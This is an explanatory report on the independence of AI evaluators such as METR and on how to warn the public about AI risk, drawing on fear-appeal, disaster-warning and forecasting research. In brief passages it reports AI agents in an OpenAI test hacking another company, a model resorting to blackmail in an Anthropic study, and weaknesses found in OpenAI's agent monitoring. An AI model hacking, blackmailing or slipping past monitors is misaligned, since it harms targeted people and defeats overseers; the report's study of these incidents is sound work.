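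METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, whose foundation Schmidt Sciences also supports METR, invested in the same round. These links don't show that a donor has influenced a finding. Donors may also create pressure to report danger, because people who fund research on AI catastrophe may be more willing to support an organisation that keeps finding it.

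METR's ties to AI companies are closer through staff than through money. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR employs former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barnes also worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. During the November investigation, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's authors, who declined. Mother Jones adds that METR disclosed the offer and would now require someone in that position to withdraw from the work.

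METR also acknowledged in May that some staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, is married to Paul Christiano, who was on OpenAI's board by November. Readers of her report would reasonably want to know whether he joined before she investigated the company. METR told Mother Jones that it took no money from the companies and tried to be open about the terms of its investigations because it was extremely important to minimise such pressures.

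Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds such disclosures insufficient. He traces connections among AI companies, evaluators and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published every detail of a conflict. He also asks how people would feel about an oil industry watchdog with similar ties to BP and Shell.

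The test is fair, and many outsiders would probably trust METR less after reading his account, but the comparison leaves out what METR has published. METR (2026) concluded in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR and Redwood staff also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. An evaluator controlled by the AI companies would have little reason to publish either result, so METR's specific criticisms deserve considerable trust. Its silence about a model or company deserves much less trust, because METR may not have been given access.

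Some facts needed to judge METR's independence may also stay private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to highly restricted, that also apply to information about METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies. Secrecy about an unreleased model is easy to justify, but it would be harder to justify hiding the terms on which a company gives its own reviewer access.

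Even an entirely independent evaluator can be wrong about how a model will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are very hard to apply outside the settings that produced them. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not solve this problem.

### How bank examiners and auditors differ

Anthropic compares its new arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In the United States, the government appoints these examiners, the law entitles them to see a bank's records, and the bank can't replace one whose findings it dislikes. Senior examiners must generally wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. METR's staff have none of this legal backing.

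Financial auditors are closer to METR's position. A listed company's board committee chooses the auditor, and the company pays. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. American law has since barred auditors from most consulting for the companies they audit. Auditors also have an advantage over METR, because a listed company needs audited accounts and so can't turn all auditors away.

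| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Why the company lets it in | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | The government | The law requires it | Formal enforcement orders, but not examination reports |
| Auditors of US listed companies | A committee of the company's board | The company needs audited accounts | A signed opinion on the accounts |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic has agreed to it | METR's reports, with some redactions |

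Bank examiners are the most independent of the three, but they tell the public the least. They can work with little publicity because they can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can't give Anthropic orders, so its influence comes mainly from publishing.

The best evidence that it matters who appoints and pays an evaluator comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that the factories met the legal limit. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to file a false report of compliance, and the factories they audited polluted less. The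 researchers made several changes together, so the study can't show which mattered most. AI evaluation also has no equivalent of a pollution reading that a second inspector can quickly repeat.

### Explain or persuade?

Beth Barnes once said METR's strategy was to be "boring and neutral and straightforward" and to "explain not persuade", but she has also warned about AI in stark terms. The Irish Times' *You should freak out* takes its title from her remarks on a 2025 podcast, where she said that AI catastrophe might be the most likely cause of death for a healthy young person in the next few years. In her 2026 statement, reproduced by Haggstrom, she wrote that the world was probably on track to build AI capable of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, quite possibly within a few years, and that any "reasonable" civilisation would be going much more slowly.

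The argument for neutrality is that people with opposite politics can use the same measurement. A senator who wants to ban superintelligence and one who wants to beat China both need to know how quickly AI is improving, and either may ignore a source they see as a campaigner. Advocacy can also make research look rigged. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers deliberately closed off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. The lead author said they wanted to educate people about the risks with a shocking demonstration. Much of the news coverage left out how hard the researchers had tried to get this result. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, dismissed such tests as designed to produce headlines.

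The argument for speaking out is that an expert's silence also affects what people believe. A doctor who thought a patient was in danger would say so when handing over the test results. If Barnes had published only time horizons and risk reviews, readers might have assumed she considered the situation acceptable. She has also seen inside several AI companies, and few people with that knowledge can speak freely.

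Evidence from other fields suggests that some kinds of advocacy hurt a scientist's credibility more than others. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain finding to a call for a particular policy. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants, not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. Siding with a political candidate appears to do more damage. In a 2023 study, Floyd Zhang told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters then trusted the journal much less and asked for fewer of its articles about COVID-19 vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

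On this evidence, Barnes could probably tell people she is frightened without losing much trust, though nobody appears to have tested this for AI evaluators. Her call for slower development is riskier because it takes a side on a disputed policy. Endorsing a candidate would be a mistake. METR could also keep such opinions out of its reports and let staff express them personally, but Barnes's personal warning attracts attention because she runs METR, so the public could easily mistake it for a METR finding.

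### What would make evaluators more independent?

The most advanced of the new arrangements embeds evaluators inside a company for long periods. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems in October. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can make limited redactions, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also tell the public what kinds of information Anthropic has removed and whether it agrees with the removals. The public would therefore see most of the results. Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, needs permission to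 publish its narrower reviews.

These terms have not yet been seriously tested. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's November report partly because the evidence could help competitors go faster, a reason that does not clearly fit the published examples of permitted redactions. That investigation was separate from the embedded arrangement, so a later report will show whether Anthropic interprets the new terms narrowly. The workload is another problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, while six people can see only a small part of what Anthropic does.

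OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access, although chief executive Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16 the company signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, whose terms Zvi Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for success). It had proposed a much broader survey.
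- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

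The public will see part of this work, but none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Employees may also be reluctant to help. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators had already asked for protection from retaliation and control over their findings.

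Laws could make such access compulsory. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that its audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A draft federal law from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require companies to hire government-licensed auditors who also judge whether their precautions are adequate. The first draft did not force companies to follow the auditors' advice, although an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. In return, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and neither party in the House seemed keen to pass it. Transformer does not mention whether the public would see the audits under either measure. If only officials and companies receive them, voters will still have to rely on organisations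 like METR.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol on a public state register and let people report their misconduct. The public would see who the auditors were, but the audit reports would go to the companies that hired them. The register would make an auditor's history easier to check, though a company could still choose the most lenient auditor listed.

*Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that could withstand deception by the company. This scale could help the public even when the evidence is secret, because "independently audited" can currently mean anything from a few days of testing to months of work inside a company.

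The European Commission has stronger legal powers than any of these evaluators. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to help, and fine a company that refuses access. The Irish Times reports that the Commission has also hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI to help its officials recognise signs that a model might escape human control. METR therefore needs companies' goodwill for its private evaluations while working for a regulator that can punish them. The Irish Times mentions no plan to publish the results, and the Act protects companies' confidential information. Unless the Commission took formal action, it could learn a great deal about the risk without the public finding out.

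Government institutes vary in how much they publish. In late 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK institute, which helps fund METR, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. President Trump's 2026 executive order also made government testing of frontier models voluntary. Transformer quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball, who objected that the administration was classifying the details of how the testing would work. If the results are classified too, the public will learn of a dangerous finding only if officials announce it.

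## What makes a warning something people can act on?

People can hear an accurate account of an evaluator's finding and still not know what to do about it. Psychologists and disaster researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly with warnings about disease, smoking and storms. They find that people are more likely to act when a warning gives them something to do and a reason to think it will work. Such warnings are difficult to write about AI, because individuals can do almost nothing at home about the most severe danger.

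### Why fear sometimes leads to action and sometimes to avoidance

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by describing a severe and likely danger. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential explanation of why some fear appeals fail, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Witte applied the model to environmental and technological risks in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

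According to the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If the threat seems small, she stops paying attention. US officials met this reaction in 1988, when they urged about 80 million households to test for radon, a natural gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded. They underestimated how serious radon was and assumed their own homes had less of it than average.

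If the threat seems serious, a person then judges whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether she can carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will probably wear it, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help will try to control her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting the people who raised it.

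People stop trying to protect themselves at what Witte calls the critical point, where the threat begins to outweigh efficacy. A person with moderate confidence in the advice does more to protect herself as the warnings become more frightening, until the danger suddenly seems insurmountable and she gives up. A campaign that responds to public apathy with a scarier film could therefore do harm unless it also gives people better advice.

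Witte placed DNA technology and radioactive waste among the dangers that people dread and feel unable to control. Advanced AI probably belongs with them. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments assured their citizens that reactors at home were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened. People who hear about catastrophic AI risk may likewise care less whether the chance is 5% or 10% than what anyone would do about it.

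### What experiments on fear appeals found

Several teams have combined the results of many experiments in meta-analyses. They usually report the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.3, the average person who saw the more frightening message scored higher than about 62% of the comparison group.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) assembled the largest collection of fear-appeal experiments up to that time. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) looked more closely at what messages told people about efficacy. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) was much stricter, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour.

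| Meta-analysis | Size | Outcome | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behaviour | Threat: 0.31, but only with high efficacy. Efficacy: 0.71, but only with high threat |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.29 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour | 0.31 |

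Bigsby and Albarracín reused about half of the earlier data, so the agreement between the averages of 0.29 and 0.31 is weaker evidence than it seems.

Peters and colleagues advise campaigners to use threats only when a pilot study shows that their message also raises efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues are more positive, having found very few circumstances in which fear appeals did not work and none in which they backfired. The disagreement is partly about what counts as working, since intentions are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a flipchart with a fear appeal did no better than one without. Averages can also hide bad results in particular groups. Tannenbaum and colleagues include a 1966 experiment in which 52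 smokers were much less likely to follow the advice after the more frightening message.

Advice seems to matter most when it explains why the action works. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.35 for fear appeals that said the recommended action was effective, compared with 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people they were capable of the action made almost no difference (0.29 with this reassurance and 0.31 without), but only one of the 84 papers they used had tested it separately, so this is weak evidence that it is useless. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, however, concluded from six earlier meta-analyses that self-efficacy, people's belief that they can take the action, is especially important.

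It is uncertain how well these results apply to AI. About 80% of the messages Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, where people can often protect themselves. The effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for environmental and social problems, which resemble AI risk more closely because no individual can solve them. The second figure comes from just 11 comparisons, but it is a reason not to expect an AI campaign to work as well as one about cancer screening.

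Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals had a larger effect when they recommended something people had to do only once, such as getting a vaccination. Of the 248 studies, 89 mentioned death, but this did not change the results in the ways psychologists had predicted from people's fear of dying. That slightly weakens the argument by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. But the deaths in these studies were mostly from causes people could avoid, which is not true of extinction.

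### How people decide whether to protect themselves

Witte's model helps explain why frightened people may do nothing. Research on disasters better explains why calm people who believe the warning may also do nothing. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes how people respond to hazards such as hurricanes, floods and chemical leaks.

The process begins when people see signs of danger, notice what others are doing, or receive a warning. They then have to notice the information and understand it. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, English-language radio broadcast warnings that missed residents who listened to Spanish stations. People who understand a warning interpret it using what they already believe about the threat, the possible protective actions, and the people responsible for dealing with it. They then typically work through five questions:

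1. Is the threat real?
2. Do I need to protect myself?
3. What could I do?
4. Which option is best?
5. Do I need to do it now?

When people can't answer one of these questions, they look for more information, often from friends or another news source. This is sensible, but they may still be checking when the disaster arrives. Even after they answer all five, practical obstacles can stop them from acting. Someone who decides to leave may have no car or nowhere to go.

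The last question is especially hard to answer for long-term risks. Lindell and Perry give the example of a forecast that puts the chance of a damaging earthquake at 67% within 30 years. The forecast gives a family no reason to strap down the water heater this weekend rather than next year, so people tend to follow the news and wait. A warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade has the same weakness. Campaigners can sometimes supply a deadline by pointing to a vote, a hearing or the last day of a consultation.

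Officials may hesitate to issue a frank warning because they fear panic. Lindell and Perry report that panic is rare, and that people who respond badly to disasters usually lack information.

### The five elements of a warning

Disaster researchers generally recommend that a warning state its source, the hazard, the place, the time and what people should do. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen drew this list from a large review of warning research in 1990.

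- **Source:** People need to know who is warning them and why that person or organisation would know. A highly credible source may persuade people to evacuate at once, even without explaining the danger.
- **Hazard:** The warning should say what could happen and what harm it would do, in ordinary words. Lindell and Perry note that many people do not understand terms such as "millirem", a unit of radiation. "Misalignment" would probably cause the same trouble.
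- **Place:** People often misjudge whether they live in the area at risk, so "low-lying areas" is less useful than a list of streets.
- **Time:** People need to know when the danger will arrive and how long they have. Many wait until the last minute to leave before a hurricane, and forget that traffic and bad weather will slow them down.
- **Guidance:** Advice has to be specific. Officials often tell residents to boil contaminated drinking water without saying whether they should also boil water for brushing teeth or washing vegetables.

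Much of the evidence for this list comes from asking people what they did in past disasters, but researchers have also tested mock alerts. In a 2016 study, Hamilton Bean and colleagues showed people very short phone messages about a nuclear explosion in an American city. Participants often found them confusing, hard to believe and frightening. The United States has since raised the limit for phone alerts from 90 characters to 360, which leaves room for all five elements.

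The nuclear study is probably the most relevant to AI, because the hazard was unfamiliar. A flood warning can be short because people already know roughly what a flood does, but they don't have that kind of knowledge about "rogue AI".

### What individuals can do about AI

Actions that help with one AI danger may be useless against another. The ratings in this table are judgements, because nobody has compared these actions in a trial.

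| Danger | Who can act | Action | Likely effect | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted hacking | Households | Turn on automatic updates and two-step login | Moderate | Easy, and mostly done once |
| Cloned voices and false payment requests | Households | Hang up and call back on a known number | High against this type of fraud | Easy, but necessary every time |
| Failure of power, banking or the internet | Households | Keep water, food, a radio and some cash | High for a few days, then low | Affordable for many people |
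| Hacking or system failure | Workplaces | Limit what AI agents can access, and practise working without them | Moderate to high | Needs managers' support |
| Engineered pathogen | Households | Follow health advice in an outbreak | Depends on the pathogen | Hard to keep up for months |
| Engineered pathogen | Companies that sell synthetic DNA | Check orders and customers | Potentially high | Only a few people can do it |
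| Loss of control | Households | No effective protection | None | Not applicable |
| Loss of control | AI company staff | Report dangers or refuse dangerous work | Potentially high | May cost them their jobs |
| All of these | Citizens | Contact representatives, vote, answer consultations | Tiny alone, potentially large together | Easy to moderate |
| All of these | Witnesses | Report incidents | Mainly protects other people | Easy if they know where to report |

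The household actions are worthwhile even for people who doubt catastrophic AI risk, because hackers, fraudsters and power cuts already exist. A campaign may be able to promote some of them, such as software updates, through advice alone, without mentioning catastrophe. In 2019, René van Bavel and colleagues published an experiment with 2,024 internet users in five European countries. Some participants read about the consequences of a cyberattack, and others read how to avoid one. Both messages led to safer behaviour, but the advice worked better, and adding the threat to it did not improve the result further.

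Checking a suspicious call is better than trying to hear whether the voice is fake, since a good clone may sound exactly like a relative. But neither checking calls nor storing water reduces the chance that AI systems escape human control. A campaign that suggested otherwise would give people false confidence and might lead them to think safety was mainly their own responsibility. According to Lindell and Perry, people who feel responsible for their own protection prepare more for earthquakes and tornadoes, but companies and governments have nearly all the means of protection against the most severe AI risks.

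Workers have more influence than households over some of these dangers. An employee at a bank or power company can ask what an AI agent is allowed to do without approval, and whether staff could keep services running if they had to switch it off. Staff at AI companies can do more. For example, protests by OpenAI employees led Greg Brockman to cancel a $25 million political gift. These employees also take greater risks, and a campaign can't reasonably ask them to take those risks without telling them what legal protection they have.

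Reporting an incident usually does little for the person who reports it, but it can help investigators warn others. Fraud victims should tell their bank and the police. California's frontier AI law also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. Most people will never see such an incident, so advice to report one is mainly for people who work with advanced systems.

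### Is the civic advice any good?

80,000 Hours has published a list of actions for people who can't work on AI risk full time. It recommends talking candidly to friends and colleagues, posting on social media, contacting elected representatives and correcting false claims in popular posts.

Conversation is the easiest of these actions, and friends often trust each other more than they trust a campaign group. It also shows people that others are worried. Its effect on policy is indirect and very hard to measure. Posting online takes as little effort, but readers can't easily tell a sincere stranger from a fake account. Correcting false claims takes more knowledge, and a reply to a popular post may give the claim a larger audience.

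Contacting a representative is the action with the best evidence behind it. In an experiment, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. The effect on AI laws could easily be smaller, because companies and investors have far more money at stake and can lobby against those laws. The surveys of congressional staff that 80,000 Hours cites are weaker evidence, because they record only the staff's opinions.

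80,000 Hours recommends that letter writers give their address, explain in their own words how the issue affects them, make one specific request and ask for a reply. It suggests writing again every six months or so. It thinks identical letters count for much less, and that a form submitted by an AI is not a credible sign that anyone cares. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* instead offers online tools that let people email, post a letter to or call lawmakers in one to three minutes. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered" in its *Take action* list, meaning extremely effective for the effort. A personal letter is probably worth more than a template, but many more people may finish a three-minute task. Bergan and Cole's result concerns phone calls, so it does not settle which approach works better.

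People should also check facts before repeating them. 80,000 Hours suggests making the point that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company. But outside investigators counted about 700 in the attack, so a constituent who wrote "hundreds" would be harder to dismiss.

Voting takes little effort, but the next election may be years away and AI is only one of many issues candidates differ on. Public consultations have fixed deadlines and attract far fewer people. When a US agency proposes a rule, it generally has to respond to significant comments. A nurse who explained how her hospital would cope without its AI systems could give the agency information that a thousand copies of a petition would not. But consultations often use technical language, so a campaign would need to explain them.

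### Turning an evaluator's finding into a warning

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives campaigners a published finding about what AI agents can do as hackers. A vague alarm based on it might read:

> Experts warn that swarms of rogue AIs are already hacking companies. Nobody is safe.

This names no expert and gives no advice. It would raise the perceived threat without raising efficacy, and under Witte's model that is how a campaign pushes people into avoidance. A national cybersecurity agency could write this instead:

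> This warning is from the national cybersecurity agency. In July, hundreds of AI agents in a test at OpenAI attacked another company's computers, according to investigators from METR and Redwood Research. Criminals could use similar AI to break into personal devices and steal money or data. Anyone in the country who uses the internet could be affected, especially people with out-of-date software. We do not know of a specific attack, but the risk exists now and may grow over the next year. Turn on automatic updates for your phone and computer today, and two-step login for your email and bank. Updates fix weaknesses that attackers could use, and two-step login can keep them out even if they have your password. If a device no longer receives updates, stop using it for banking. These steps will not prevent every attack.

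The second version has all five elements and explains why the advice works. It also separates the investigators' finding from the agency's judgement about criminals, because the investigators did not study attacks on households.

The warning is weakest on place and time. "Anyone in the country" and "over the next year" are accurate but barely help a person decide whether to act today. More precise details would help only if the agency had evidence for them, because a source can lose credibility by warning of dangers that never arrive. If the agency learned that attackers were exploiting a fault in a particular router, it could name the model, say when the attacks began and tell owners how to install the fix.

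### Can civic action give people a sense of efficacy?

A letter to a representative will almost certainly not prevent an AI catastrophe by itself. Witte's model, however, was designed largely for actions such as using sunscreen, which protects the person who wears it. She even classifies angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as fear control. That seems too narrow, because protesters may be trying to reduce the danger in the only way open to them, and they sometimes succeed.

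People's sense that they can help solve a shared problem depends partly on whether they think their group can succeed. In experiments published in 2016, Philipp Jugert and colleagues gave students information suggesting that people acting together could or could not do much about environmental problems. Students who read the more hopeful version felt more capable themselves and intended to do more. The experiments measured only intentions, and people more readily intend to save energy than to lobby a legislature.

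In a 1987 review, Susan Fiske found that most Americans considered nuclear war horrifying but seldom worried about it and did nothing to prevent it. Those who took political action tended to find the issue more important and to believe that they could influence politics. This does not prove that the belief made them act, since taking part in a campaign can also make people more confident.

Action may help people to live with the fear too. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 young American adults about climate anxiety. Among those who took collective action, anxiety was less strongly linked to symptoms of depression. They found no such pattern for individual actions such as recycling. People with better mental health may find it easier to join groups, but the result gives AI campaigners a reason to invite people to a meeting as well as asking them to send an email.

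### Do warnings without remedies make people fatalistic?

Some people object that warning the public about a danger it can't escape is cruel and useless. *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that people often feel helpless and frustrated when they first hear about the risk. Experiments support this concern. Witte and Allen found in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) that strong fear appeals could provoke avoidance or resentment as well as useful action, and that they changed behaviour most when they also made a strong case that people could do something effective about the threat.

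A message without a remedy does not necessarily backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without efficacy statements were less effective on average but not harmful. People who receive no advice may fall back on what they already know, which works for smoking but probably not for AI. Studies rarely test messages that tell people the advice is ineffective and difficult to follow, partly because researchers consider this unethical. Bigsby and Albarracín found eight such comparisons, with 543 people in total. These showed no clear harm but are too few to rule it out.

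Silence also does harm, because voters who haven't heard about a danger that only governments can reduce have no reason to demand that governments reduce it. The objection is therefore stronger against a warning that stops at "we may all die" than against one that includes who could help and how to reach them.

The remedy also has to be credible. Campaigners can offer DNA screening for engineered pathogens, but for loss of control over AI they can honestly promise only more time for research. An appeal might say: "You can't protect your family from this at home. Congress could require outside safety checks before companies build more powerful systems. The checks might not be enough, but your representative votes on them next Thursday, and this is her office number."

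## How can a campaign describe an uncertain and disputed risk accurately?

A warning can give good advice and still mislead people about how likely the danger is. This is a particular problem for AI campaigns because published estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 90%, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. Campaigners can still check how well forecasters have done on smaller questions, and they can choose words that most people understand the same way.

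### How to score a forecast

Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which rewards good calibration. For a single event the score is (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Organisers average the scores over many events, and a lower average is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance, and one of them happens. The nine that don't happen add 0.1² = 0.01 each, and the one that does adds 0.9² = 0.81. The forecaster's score is the average, (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. Someone who gave every event a 50% chance would score 0.25.

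| Forecast for each of the ten events | Brier score if one happens |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.90 |

The forecaster who said 0% was certain that nothing would happen, yet scored almost as well as the one who said 10%. Ten events are too few to tell them apart. If the true probability of an event is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is the same for every forecaster, so only the second reflects skill. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) uses this fact to compare contestants. When *p* is 10%, a forecast of 0% worsens the expected score by only 0.01 per event. It would take well over a hundred such events to distinguish the two forecasters with reasonable confidence.

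### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

A forecasting tournament couldn't fairly test Evan Hubinger's estimate of a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction within ten years. Forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and then a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 while a forecast of 0% gets a perfect 0. So the person who predicted the lowest risk will always seem to have won, even if the danger was real and humanity was lucky to survive.

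Hubinger's phrase "greater than 10%" is also a problem, because it covers everything from just over 10% to near certainty. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) says that questions in forecasting tournaments have to be specific, limited in time and easy to verify. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade doesn't meet these requirements, because it wouldn't be proved wrong if people survived the decade.

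In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. That is a good reason not to present a 10% risk as a scientific finding, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, because nobody can test a claim that the risk is zero either.

Forecasters can answer questions that events will settle soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes some suitable questions. Americans reported almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI improves slowly and $31 billion if it improves rapidly. Experts also gave a 25% chance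 that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them, but without the rule about first releases, both sides could have claimed to be right.

Some participants in these debates now have track records. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters" who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments, about threats to humanity. Events had settled 38 of the 172 questions by mid-2025, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated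 AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

A campaign could publish the track record of any forecaster it quotes. This would help people judge the forecaster, but it wouldn't validate a forecast of extinction, because nobody knows how far skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

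### Is AI a young person's greatest risk of death?

Comparisons with everyday dangers can be easier to grasp than a percentage alone. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, METR's Beth Barnes said that for someone young and healthy, an AI catastrophe "just might be your highest mortality risk in the next few years". Readers can use official death rates to work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for her to be right.

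Accidents, including accidental drug overdoses, are the leading cause of death among young Americans. The CDC, the US public health agency, lists 11,705 accidental deaths at ages 15–24 and 23,019 at ages 25–34 in *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024*. Those are rates of about 26 and 50 per 100,000 people. In 2025, the death rates from all causes for these age groups were 61.6 and 111.1 per 100,000 (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026, *Mortality in the United States*). If "the next few years" means three, the younger group's risk of accidental death is 3 × 26 = 78 per 100,000, or about 0.08%.

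| Age | Three-year risk of dying in an accident | Three-year risk of dying from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 0.15% | 0.33% |

Barnes's claim is therefore true if a young adult's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within three years is above roughly 0.08% to 0.15%. That chance would have to be about twice as high to exceed the risk from all other causes of death combined. A healthy person who takes no drugs and rarely drives has a lower accident risk than average, so the threshold for her is lower.

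These probabilities are small, but the real risk does not obviously exceed them. In the same interview, Barnes gave the illustration of a 1% chance of an AI takeover, which would have a 10% chance of causing extinction, for a combined 0.1% chance of extinction. If that applied to the next three years, it would exceed the accident risk of an average 20-year-old but not of an average 30-year-old. Deaths in a takeover that stopped short of extinction would add to the risk of dying.

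The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2030. Their median estimate was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Over four years, the accident risk is about 0.10% for the younger group and 0.20% for the older group. Under the slow-progress estimate, Barnes's claim would be false even if the catastrophe killed everyone. Under the rapid-progress estimate, it would be true for the younger group if the catastrophe killed more than about a tenth of people, and for the older group if it killed more than about a fifth.

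Barnes's claim that AI might be the biggest killer of the young depends as much on how rarely young people die as on how dangerous AI is. At ages 65–74, AI would have to carry a risk of more than 5% over three years to outweigh all other causes. The accident figures also come from death certificates, while the AI figures come from opinion. The claim is defensible with the word "might", but it would not be if a poster left that word out.

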